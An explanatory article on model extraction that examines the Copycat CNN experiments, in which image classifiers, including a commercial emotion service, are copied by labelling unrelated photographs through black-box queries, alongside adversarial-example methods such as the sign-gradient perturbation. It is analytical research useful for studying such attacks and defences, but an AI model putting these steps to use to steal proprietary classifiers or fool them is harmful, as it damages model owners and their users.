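# Does a convolutional network need training images from its own domain? The hypothesis behind copying classifiers with unrelated images

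## What does it mean to say that a network can do without images from its own domain?

Convolutional neural networks, for years the standard tool for sorting images into classes, normally learn from labelled examples of the kind of images they will later sort. A classifier of facial expressions, for example, learns from labelled faces. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, started with a network that sorted photographs of faces into seven expressions: fear, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise, happiness and neutral. They showed it about 3.4 million photographs from ImageNet and Microsoft COCO, two public collections of pictures of everyday things, and recorded the expression it returned for each. They then trained a second network on those pairs of photograph and expression. On a test set of faces, the second network scored 83.0%, against 88.7% for the first.

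Most of those labels cannot have been right, because the images, such as those of buses, had no facial expression to label. The group took the outcome as support for the general hypothesis that convolutional networks "do not need to be trained with examples of the problem domain" to work there. The problem domain is the kind of image a classifier is meant to sort, in this case faces. Images from outside it are non-domain images, although researchers disagree about how strictly to draw that line.

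The hypothesis can mean at least three things, and the experiment with the expressions supports some of them far better than others. We need a few terms to tell them apart.

### What a convolutional classifier computes

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each perhaps three pixels by three, over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the products, so a filter whose weights suit a vertical edge gives a large result wherever such an edge occurs. Because each filter uses the same weights at every position, a convolutional network needs far fewer adjustable numbers than one that connects every input to every unit, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues explain in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural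 Networks* (2019). A simple non-linear step follows, usually setting negative results to zero, and the next layer applies its own filters to the output.

After many such layers the image has become a list of numbers that no longer correspond to pixels. In VGG-16, the network design that the Brazilian group used, the list just before the final scores has 4,096 entries. One can think of it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, the feature space, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. The last layer turns the point into one score per class by taking a weighted sum of the entries for each class. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) writes the whole classifier in this two-part form:

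$$f(x) = W^\top \phi(x)$$

Here φ(x) is the position of image x in feature space and W holds the weights of the last layer. Nearly all of the network's computation goes into producing φ(x), and the last layer only divides feature space into regions.

The raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to 1. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

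$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network classifies faces into only three expressions and gives one face the scores 2 for happiness, 1 for surprise and 0 for fear. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a photograph of a bus gets scores of −6, −7 and −8, because nothing in it looks much like any expression, the probabilities are the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its output can be the same whether the evidence for every class is weak or strong.

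This is why the classifier assigns an expression even to an image of a bus. It cannot return "none of these", because the probabilities must sum to 1 over the listed classes, and one class will normally have the highest probability. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), which deals with radio signals but uses the same function, points out that forcing the total to 1 is reasonable only if the listed classes cover every possible input. When they do not, the classifier assigns an unfamiliar input to the most similar known class, often with high confidence, according to *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition* (2021).

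A designer can put a check in front of the classifier, but it only works if users can't bypass it. Correia-Silva's group also queried a commercial emotion-recognition service from Microsoft. The cheaper version of that service required the customer to specify where the face was. The group always marked the whole picture as the face, and the service returned an emotion for pictures that may have contained no face.

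### From answers to a copy

The target is the classifier under attack, and the copy is the network that learns from the target's outputs. Papers also call the target a victim, oracle or teacher, and the copy a copycat, knockoff, substitute, surrogate or student. The query set is the set of images that the copier sends to the target.

This kind of copying needs only black-box access, meaning the copier can submit an image and read the answer but cannot see the target's weights, design or training data. Commercial prediction services generally work this way. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes interfaces that accept inputs and return outputs but reveal nothing else about the model.

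How much information an answer contains depends on its form. A soft label is the full list of probabilities, such as 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in the example above. A hard label is only the name of the most probable class, "happiness", which becomes the list 1, 0, 0 for training. It omits the fact that the target rated surprise well above fear for this image, which the soft label includes. The experiment with the expressions used only hard labels.

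Training the copy then works like any other training. The copy starts with some set of weights, produces its own probabilities for a query image, and receives a penalty that grows with the distance between those probabilities and the target's label. The usual penalty is the cross-entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k t_k \log p_k$$

where t is the target's label and p the copy's output. With a hard label all the terms but one vanish, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the copy gave to the target's class. If the copy gave "happiness" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. At 0.9 it is 0.11. The training procedure nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the average penalty, and repeats this over the query set several times. Whether the label is true plays no part in the calculation.

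The method descends from distillation, a technique for training one network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), usually so that a small network can stand in for a large one. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard form, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015. It uses soft labels and often softens them further by dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 4, the example becomes 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, which gives the student more information about how the teacher ranks the classes it did not choose. The person distilling a network often owns the teacher and has its training images, but a copier with black-box access may have neither the images nor the probabilities.

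A copy can also start from a pretrained network instead of random weights. Such a network has already learned another task from a large collection of images. The copier replaces its last layer, since the new task has different classes, and continues training on the new data, starting from the filters learned in the first task. In the expression experiment, both the target and the copy started from a network that had already learned to recognise people's faces. Correia-Silva and colleagues generally advised preferring a pretrained network whose original task is close to the problem domain, when one exists.

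### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to ask how good a copy is. Accuracy is the share of test images from the problem domain that a network classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share of test images on which copy and target give the same answer, right or wrong. In the notation of Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, with f for the target, f̂ for the copy and y for the true class of each of N test images:

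$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big) \qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 counts 1 when the equation in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Many papers also report relative accuracy, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the target's. The Brazilian group calls this "performance over target network", and for the expressions it came to 93.7%. (Their accuracies are averages over the classes, so that a rare expression counts as much as a common one.)

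Relative accuracy sounds like a measure of how much of the target the copy has captured. It isn't. Take ten test images:

| Images | True expression | Target's answer | Copy's answer | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | happiness | happiness | happiness | yes |
| 5–7 | sadness | anger | sadness | no |
| 8–10 | surprise | surprise | fear | no |

The target and the copy each classify seven of the ten images correctly, so both have an accuracy of 70% and the copy's relative accuracy is 100%. But they agree on only four images, so fidelity is 40%.

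The accuracies of two networks limit how high or low fidelity can be. If the networks score a and b, they must agree on at least a + b − 1 of the images, because both are right on at least that share, and they can agree on at most 1 minus the gap between a and b. Stanton and colleagues use this to warn against reading too much into agreement, since a network with 75% accuracy and one with 95% must agree on at least 70% of images even if neither was copied from the other. In the experiment with expressions, the published accuracies of 88.7% and 83.0% show only that fidelity was between 71.7% and 94.3%.

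Correia-Silva and colleagues wrote that a perfect copy should reach the same accuracy as the target, which they explained as hitting and missing the same images. Hitting and missing the same images guarantees equal accuracy, but the reverse is not true, as the ten images show. A relative accuracy above 100% proves that the copy is imperfect, since a network that always agreed with its target would have the same accuracy.

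The two measures differ in practice. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of small clothing pictures using the target's own training set-up and even the same random starting weights and order of images, which no real copier would have. Agreement on the test set still reached only 93.7%, on a task where the base accuracy was about 90%. On images of random pixels, agreement ranged from 59% to 66%, so a fidelity figure means little unless one knows which images were used to measure it. Harder tasks can show lower agreement. In *ADS-C* (2026), which studies a defence against copying, copies of undefended targets agreed with them on 83% of images in a ten-class task and 49% in a hundred-class task.

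A student can also copy its teacher closely and still be a mediocre classifier. Stanton and colleagues trained a small digit classifier on only 200 images, reaching around 85% accuracy, and then distilled it into a network with the same architecture using a very large set of handwritten characters. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images, so it reproduced most of the teacher's mistakes.

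The Brazilian group measured accuracy, which is the right measure of whether a network can work in a domain without having trained on images from it. Testing whether the second network is a copy of the first, in the sense of sharing its particular errors, requires measuring fidelity instead.

### Three readings of the hypothesis

The sentence about not needing "examples of the problem domain" does not specify who does not need them or what they may have instead, so it can mean any of the following.

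- (a) No domain data is needed anywhere. A network could learn to classify facial expressions although no face had played a part in its training, in the training of whatever labelled its images, or in its pretraining.
- (b) The copy needs no domain images in its query set, provided that a target with training on such images supplies the labels.
- (c) The copy needs no domain images in its query set and no other help either, such as pretraining on a closely related task. The target's labels on non-domain images are enough.

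The 2018 experiments do not test reading (a), although the paper's wording, taken literally, is closest to it. The paper presents the experiments as a way of finding out whether a convolutional network requires training data from its problem domain. In the facial case, however, the target had learned from five collections of labelled face photographs, and those faces had shaped the filters and decision boundaries behind every label it gave to a bus or a dog. The copy's query set may have contained no domain images, but they were still necessary to the result, because without them there would have been no target to query. The same is true of every experiment in which a copy learns a task from a target that learned it from domain images, however unrelated the query images are.

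The group's later statements are narrower. In a follow-up study, Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2021), in *Copycat CNN*, hypothesise that one may not need domain data "to successfully copy a model", and add that hard labels suffice. In their formula for training the copy, the target network supplies every label, and they define the target as a network trained on a private set of domain images. Silva (2023), in *Copycat CNN*, a thesis by the first author, also describes copying a model with publicly available images and the model's own responses. Both statements are versions of (b), which copying experiments can confirm or refute.

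Reading (c) is harder to assess because it depends on details that many papers leave out. The facial copy of 2018 is not evidence for it, because a network that starts from face-recognition weights has already been trained on faces, even if its query set had none. For their other two tasks, sorting everyday objects and spotting crosswalks in satellite pictures, the group started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which give more general help. A test of (c) would have to vary the starting weights and hold the rest fixed, or at least include a report of them. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only 18 stated whether the copy had started from pretrained weights, and 7 stated whether the target had.

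## Do adversarial examples show that training images can come from anywhere?

When Correia-Silva and colleagues proposed in 2018 that unrelated images would do, they had a reason that did not depend on their own experiments. It came from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The paper gives its reasoning in a few scattered sentences. Put in order, the steps are:

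1. A change too small for a person to notice can change a network's answer.
2. So the space that the network divides into classes is larger than the region its training images occupy.
3. So the network does not need to operate in its problem domain.
4. So it does not need training images from that domain in order to operate there.

The introduction skips from step 1 to step 3, and step 2 appears later as an assumption behind the method. Steps 1 and 2 are true, and the first problem in the argument is the word "operate".

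### Small changes that alter the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect. They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, picked a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

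The last condition keeps each of the m pixel values in the valid range from 0 to 1. The exact minimum is generally too hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every image they tried, they found a near-identical one that the network misclassified. They made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. A network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly when they had so much noise that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Changes made for one network also caused errors in another. The group trained two networks on separate halves of a digit collection, made adversarial digits for one of them, and enlarged the changes to an average size of 0.1. The other network misclassified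 43% of these digits, compared with 2.7% of digits with random noise of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is that networks are too linear. Take a score that is simply a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If every pixel moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight of 0.01 and a shift of one brightness level in 255, the score rises by about 5.9, which multiplies the odds in favour of that class by about 365. For a real network, the same idea gives a quick recipe:

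$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here J is the training penalty for image x with true class y and weights θ, and η is the change to the image. Each pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the penalty. With ε at 0.25, one digit classifier misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave quite non-linearly even within a small change to an image, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) lists other explanations, including features that predict the class well but that a small change can disrupt. Theoretical work continues, for instance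 in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Step 1 depends only on the existence of adversarial examples, which nobody disputes.

### Confident answers far from the training images

Adversarial examples are an odd basis for step 2, because they differ only slightly from ordinary images, and an altered picture of a panda still shows a panda. Step 2 is true simply because a network computes an answer for any grid of numbers of the right size. ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million images, a tiny fraction of the possible 224-by-224 colour images, whose number has more than 362,000 digits.

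A classifier can be very confident about images that are far from its training images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) repeatedly mutated images and kept the one that scored highest for each class. With a digit classifier, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked nothing like digits but received 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, which has 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. When they mutated pixels independently, median confidence reached only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. When they instead mutated small formulas that produced regular patterns by computing each pixel's colour from its position, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

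Their leading explanation is that a classifier only learns to divide up the space of images. The region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the area that class's training examples occupy, so an image deep inside the region can get high confidence without resembling any of them. Step 2 is based on this work and the two papers on adversarial examples.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) later proved a result of this kind in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is the usual non-linear step, which sets negative numbers to zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every class score changes linearly with the input. A straight path that starts at zero and continues forever must therefore eventually enter a region it never leaves.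 From there each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the score with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, and the probability that softmax gives that class approaches 1.

A network with one input and two classes is enough to see this. Let the scores be

$$s_A(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad s_B(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$$

and suppose that the training examples of class A lie near 2 and those of class B near 4.

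| Input x | Score for A | Score for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | A, 88% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | B, 88% |
| 10 | 10 | 24 | B, over 99.999% |

The network is most confident at 10, where it has no training examples. For negative inputs, both scores stay at zero, so the probabilities stay at 50%. The theorem excludes regions like this, where two classes' scores have the same slope. Hein and colleagues think such regions hardly ever arise in normally trained networks.

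Pixel values cannot grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, but the measurements support a similar conclusion. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, and 82.5% on smoothed noise.

### Returning an answer and getting it right

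These findings show that networks return answers, often confident ones, for images from outside their domain. Step 3 is true if that is what "operate" means. But the hypothesis is about networks that classify correctly, and the findings are not evidence that networks do so outside their domain. A bred pattern has no correct class, and an adversarial example is by definition an image that the network gets wrong.

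The argument still fails if "operate" has the same meaning in every step. If it means returning an answer, step 4 is true but trivial, because an untrained network with random weights also returns an expression for every face. If it means classifying correctly, step 3 has no evidence. All the networks in these experiments had also learned from images of their own domain, so none is an example of a network that worked without such images.

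The method section of the 2018 paper suggests a more modest argument. The group expects the target's labels on unrelated images to capture the "nuances of the feature space" well enough to train another network. This argument is about copying, and it needs different support, namely evidence that the target's answers outside the domain give information about its answers inside it.

### Two classifiers that agree everywhere except in the domain

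They need not, as a small example shows. Let the input again be a single number, this time between 0 and 10, and let the problem domain be the stretch from 4 to 6. A positive score means "happiness" and a negative score "sadness". The target is

$$f(x) = x - 5$$

and a second classifier adds four ReLU terms:

$$g(x) = f(x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4.5) + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5.5) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-6)$$

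Below 4 all the extra terms are zero. Above 6 they cancel exactly.

| Input x | In the domain? | Score f(x) | Score g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −4 | −4 |
| 3 | no | −2 | −2 |
| 4.5 | yes | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5.5 | yes | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 7 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | no | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the test set consists of sad faces at 4.5 and happy faces at 5.5. Then f classifies every face correctly and g misclassifies them all. A copier who queried only outside the domain could not tell which of the two they were copying, no matter how many queries they made, even if they saw the exact scores. Training a copy to match every answer would not help, because f and g both give those answers.

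The extra terms adapt a construction that Jagielski and colleagues used to prove that some networks are infeasible to copy exactly. It uses a second layer of ReLUs to confine such a bump to a small box in many dimensions. If the box constrains k pixels with 256 possible values each, a copier may need on the order of 256ᵏ queries to find it, because each query that misses rules out only one possible position. For ten pixels, that is about 10²⁴ queries.

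Training a network on faces would probably never produce g, but that objection depends on how training works, which the original argument never mentions. Real networks can also behave similarly inside the domain and differently outside it. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 classifier with noise images added, and penalised it for being confident about them. Its error on the ordinary test images was 8.87%, the same as the first classifier's, but its average confidence on noise was 10.0%, down from 82.5% and the lowest possible with ten classes. So a network's performance in its domain does little to determine its answers elsewhere. Someone copying a classifier with unrelated images relies on the same connection, but has to use the classifier's answers elsewhere to infer its behaviour in the domain.

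That connection exists loosely in ordinary networks. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then showed each network the images evolved to fool the other. The two networks gave the same label to 46% of the images when trained on digits and 64% when trained on ImageNet, compared with about 10% and 0.1% by chance. Because the images were tuned to one network of the pair, these figures may well understate how often such networks agree on unfamiliar images in general.

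Adversarial examples are a problem for the argument. If a target can give different answers to two images that a person cannot tell apart, its answer to one is weak evidence about its answer to the other. Its answer to a photograph of a bus seems even weaker evidence about its answer to a face.

### What would repair the argument

The inference would be reasonable if two further premises held. First, the target's answers to images from outside the domain must depend on the same features it uses to separate the classes within the domain. Second, the copy must generalise from those answers to images in the domain roughly as the target does.

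How informative a network's labels are depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 samples of random noise to a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. It gave some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of them. Almost half of these confident labels were "frog", and none were "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck". Someone copying the network with only these confident labels would have no examples for five of the ten classes. The patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved are more encouraging for copying, since many contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. This suggests that labels on strange images can reflect useful features, at least when the images have some structure.

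The premise about generalisation holds exactly in some simple cases. If a target's score is a weighted sum of n pixel values plus a constant, it has n + 1 unknown numbers, and n + 1 suitably varied queries with exact scores determine them all, wherever the query images come from.

Jagielski and colleagues did something similar for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLUs. They moved along random lines through the input space and looked for points where the slope of the scores changed, which happens when a unit switches on or off. They used these changes to recover the weights, and the resulting copy agreed with its target on all test samples. With many inputs, each unit switches along a flat surface that extends across the whole space, so it can be found far from the domain. The bump in the one-dimensional example had no such surface to reveal it, and in deeper networks a bump can go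 undetected even with many inputs.

Their method also needed raw scores at 64-bit precision and a known type of network. The 2018 experiments used hard labels and a much deeper network, so no similar guarantee applies to their result. If deep networks were close to linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed, the linear case might partly carry over. They found that when a deep digit classifier and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial example, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. But both had trained on digits, so this shows that classifiers trained on the same domain can behave similarly beyond it. A copy trained on unrelated images has to do the reverse and match the original on domain images. Whether it can depends on conditions that researchers have tested separately, including in experiments where wrong-looking labels still taught a correct classifier.

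The narrower hypothesis in Correia-Silva and colleagues' 2021 paper concerns only copying, and they no longer derive it from adversarial examples. They cite the fooling images as motivation, and accept that the method needs labels for every class and that "there is no guarantee that it will work for all problems". The hypothesis may hold for facial expressions but not for some other task, and only experiments can show where it holds.

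## What did the Copycat experiments do and find?

Correia-Silva and colleagues introduced their method, Copycat, in 2018 and tried it on three tasks and one commercial service. They revised it for the 2021 paper and tested it on seven tasks. The revised version has five steps:

1. Collect a large and varied set of photographs from public collections.
2. Discard any labels that come with them.
3. Send each photograph to the target and record the one class it returns.
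4. Balance the classes, so that each has the same number of photographs.
5. Train the copy on the photographs and the recorded classes.

The same photographs will do for any number of targets, since only the recorded classes change.

Balancing matters because a target rarely labels unrelated photographs evenly across its classes. Suppose a target with three classes labels 70,000 photographs "happiness", 25,000 "surprise" and 5,000 "fear". To get about 33,000 of each, the copier drops more than half of the "happiness" photographs at random, repeats some of the "surprise" ones, and uses each "fear" photograph six or seven times. Repetition gives fear more weight in the copy's training, but it adds no new information about where the target's boundary for that class lies.

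In 2018 the group had instead tried giving the copy's training set the same class proportions as the target's. This meant discarding more than 40% of the images and did not help, perhaps because too few were left.

### The training objective

Correia-Silva and colleagues write the 2021 method as two equations:

$$g_{\phi^*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\phi(\hat{x}_i),\ \sigma(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{x}_i))\big)$$

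$$\sigma(\hat{y})_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y}_k = \max_j \hat{y}_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The target is f, and θ* are its weights, which training has already fixed. The i-th non-domain photograph is x̂ᵢ. The target's soft label for it is ŷ, and the function σ turns that into a hard label. The copy is g, with adjustable weights φ. (In the earlier formula for a classifier, φ instead stood for an image's position in feature space.) The copy has its own letter because its design may differ from the target's. ℒ is the penalty, for example the cross-entropy, and "arg min" means the choice of φ that makes the penalty smallest. The equation shows the penalty for a single photograph, but training lowers it over the whole query set.

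In 2018 the group assumed that the copier knew the average of the target's training images, which many networks subtract from each input before processing it. This gave the 2018 copies a little information about the domain beyond the target's labels, since the average of many face photographs, for example, is a blurred face. The 2021 copies did not use this image.

### Three tasks and a commercial service

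The 2018 query set had 3,297,259 images from ImageNet and 123,403 from Microsoft COCO. Both target and copy used VGG-16, and each copy trained for at most five passes through its data.

For each task, the group also put together a small set of domain images of the kind a copier might collect. For expressions, the small set came from a collection of faces that were not used to train or test the target. It had 65,660 images, but most were altered versions (rotated, blurred, cropped and so on) of 980 photographs. For objects, the target learned nine classes from CIFAR-10, and the small set came from STL-10, a similar collection. For crosswalks, the target learned from satellite pictures of Europe, and the small set showed America and Asia.

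These sets allowed three comparisons with the non-domain copy. The first network learned from the small set with its true labels, as someone might do instead of copying. The second learned from the same images with the target's labels. The third started as the non-domain copy and trained further on the small set, also with the target's labels.

| Training data | Expressions | Objects | Crosswalks | Microsoft service |
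|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own training set | 88.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% | 35.1% |
| Small domain set, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% | – |
| Small domain set, target's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% | 35.4% |
| Non-domain images, target's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% | 34.1% |
| Non-domain images, then small domain set, target's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% | 34.8% |

The non-domain copy's relative accuracy is 98.6% for objects (94.0 ÷ 95.3) and 99.2% for crosswalks. For expressions, the table's rounded accuracies give 93.6%, but the paper reports 93.7%, presumably because the group divided before rounding.

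These ratios make the copies look closer to their targets than error counts do. The expression target misclassified 11.3% of the test faces and its non-domain copy misclassified 17.0%, or about 50% more errors. The copy made 28% more errors than the target for objects and 19% more for crosswalks.

The non-domain copies did better on all three tasks than networks trained on the small domain set with true labels. For expressions, the lead was only half a percentage point, or about six faces in a test set of 1,236. For objects, it was almost twelve points, but the query set was far larger than the small domain set and included photographs of the objects being classified.

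Relabelling the small set with the target's answers improved accuracy on every task, most of all for objects, where it rose from 82.1% to 90.0%. Since the images stayed the same, the labels must account for the gain. The group suggests that copying a target's predictions, including its mistakes, may help more than correct labels. The altered images may also have contributed, because a blurred or cropped photograph keeps its true label even when little of the object is left, whereas the target labels each version separately.

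Further training on domain images raised the expression copy from 83.0% to 87.4%, but barely changed the other two. So the expression copy learned something from the small set that it had not learned from 3.4 million unrelated photographs. The group had also converted those photographs to greyscale for this task, because most of the face collections were grey and copies trained on colour images scored about 2% lower. A copier would have to know or guess that greyscale images would work better.

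### What the result for the Microsoft service means

The Microsoft service returned eight emotions, but the group dropped "contempt", which came up fewer than 60 times in 3.42 million answers. The non-domain copy reached 97.3% of the service's accuracy. This experiment is the closest to a real attack, since the group knew nothing about the network behind the service.

This result is the weakest of the four as evidence of copying, though. The service classified only 35.1% of the test faces correctly, compared with the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven expressions. The copy classified 34.1% correctly. With accuracies this low, the copy could have agreed with the service on nearly every face or on none, although complete disagreement is hard to believe of a network trained on millions of the service's answers.

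The copy also would not have been much use on these faces. The network trained on 980 labelled photographs and their altered versions scored 82.5% on the same test.

### Seven tasks

For the 2021 paper, Correia-Silva and colleagues removed duplicates from the query set, leaving 3,088,392 images, and added tasks with more classes. The target and the copy again used VGG-16. The last three columns give relative accuracy.

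| Task | Classes | Target's accuracy | Copy from small domain set | Copy from non-domain images | Copy from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human actions in video frames | 101 | 69.2% | 58.3% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 99.6% | 94.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Facial expressions | 7 | 88.7% | 93.8% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Everyday objects | 9 | 95.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Pedestrian or no pedestrian | 2 | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
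| House numbers | 10 | 92.4% | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Traffic signs | 30 | 97.9% | 84.2% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

The copies trained on unrelated photographs labeled by their targets averaged 98.8% of the targets' accuracy. The copy of the action classifier did worst, at 96.7% of its target's accuracy, or about 67% accuracy. A network trained on the small set of domain images set aside for the copier, with their true labels, reached 29.7%. The copy's advantage over the network trained on domain images was larger on this task than on any other.

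The result for handwritten digits is perhaps the most surprising. The copy came within half a point of a nearly perfect target, even though the digits are small white shapes on black and hardly anything in ImageNet looks like that.

To see how much the results depended on chance, the group trained the expression target three times, with different starting weights and a different order of images, and copied each version once. The targets scored 90.9%, 90.0% and 89.8%. The copies' relative accuracy averaged 96.68%, with a standard deviation of 1.32 points. The 98.1% in the table is therefore on the high side for this task, and a one-point difference between two tasks may be due to chance. Chance may also explain why the traffic-sign copy seemed to get slightly worse with extra domain images. The group repeated only the expression experiment, so these runs don't show whether the other tasks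 vary as much.

On facial expression recognition, relative accuracy rose from 93.7% in 2018 to 98.1% in 2021, even though the later copy had no access to the average image. Balancing the classes may explain the rise, but duplicates were also removed, and no experiment tested the changes separately.

The 2021 paper describes its figures as accuracies averaged over the classes, but the 2023 thesis reports the same results as F1-scores, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The F1-score for a class combines how often the network is right when it returns that class with the share of the class's images it finds. The two measures are usually close when a classifier does well, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to the ratios.

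### How many photographs a copy needs

The group also trained copies on random subsets of 100,000, 500,000, 1 million, 1.5 million and 3 million photographs. Accuracy leveled off at about 100,000 for most tasks, but the action classifier needed about 1 million.

Part of the reason may be the number of examples per class. Once the classes are balanced, 100,000 photographs provide 10,000 examples for each of ten digits, and 1 million provide about 9,900 for each of 101 actions. The number varies more in the other tasks, where 100,000 photographs provide about 3,300 examples for each of 30 traffic signs and 50,000 for each of the two pedestrian classes. Still, a copier should expect to need more queries when a target has more classes.

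The levelling-off at 100,000 photographs was clearer for some tasks than for others. When the group estimated the cost of an attack, they counted a copy as successful above 90% relative accuracy. They budgeted 500,000 photographs for actions, expressions, pedestrians and house numbers, and 100,000 for digits, objects and traffic signs. Copying the Microsoft service took more photographs. Relative accuracy was 90.3% with 1 million, 96.2% with 1.5 million and 96.4% with 3 million.

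Further training on the small set of domain images let some copies reach their final performance with fewer non-domain photographs. Domain images can therefore reduce the number of queries needed, even when they barely improve the finished copy.

### Copying into a different network

So far each copy had the same design as its target, but a real copier might not know that design. The group therefore used labels from the VGG-16 targets to train copies with the design of AlexNet, an older and shallower network. A drop in accuracy could then come from the copying or from AlexNet itself, which may be unable to do the task as well as VGG-16 however it is trained. To separate these causes, the group also trained AlexNet on the target's own training images with their true labels. The copies' accuracies below are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

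| Task | VGG-16 target | AlexNet, target's own training images | AlexNet copy, non-domain images | Copy relative to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 69.2% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 78.0% |
| Digits | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Expressions | 88.7% | 79.3% | 74.2% | 83.7% |
| Objects | 95.2% | 90.9% | 86.6% | 91.0% |
| Pedestrians | 99.9% | 90.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| House numbers | 92.4% | 89.7% | 84.6% | 91.6% |
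| Traffic signs | 97.9% | 96.8% | 93.8% | 95.8% |

For facial expressions, the AlexNet copy scored 14.5 points below the target, a VGG-16. An AlexNet trained on real faces was already 9.4 points below the target, and the copy, trained on unrelated photographs labeled by the target, was another 5.1 points lower. When the copy was also a VGG-16, it scored only 1.7 points below the target. The method therefore also worked when the copy had a different architecture, but the loss was larger.

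The pedestrian task gave the opposite result. AlexNet scored 90.8% after training on 23,520 real images from the domain and 97.7% after training on millions of unrelated images that a better network had labelled. The group does not explain this. One obvious possible explanation is the difference in the number of images. Another is that the training run on real images went badly, since 90.8% is low for a two-class task that VGG-16 solves almost perfectly.

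Both networks stack convolutional layers and end with fully connected ones, so this experiment changed the copy's size much more than its architecture.

### A map of feature space

The results indicate that the target's answers to unrelated photographs were informative. To find out why, the 2021 paper examines the target's internal activations. If bus photographs that the target labels "happiness" produce activations like those produced by happy faces, a copy that learns to classify the buses may also learn to classify the faces.

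The group ran domain and non-domain images through the digit target and the expression target, and recorded the 4,096 numbers that give each image's position in feature space. They then plotted the images in two dimensions with t-SNE, a standard method for visualizing high-dimensional data. In both plots, the domain images formed one cluster per class. The non-domain images were more scattered, but they lay next to domain images of the same class. The group concluded that natural photographs cover the part of feature space that the copy needs.

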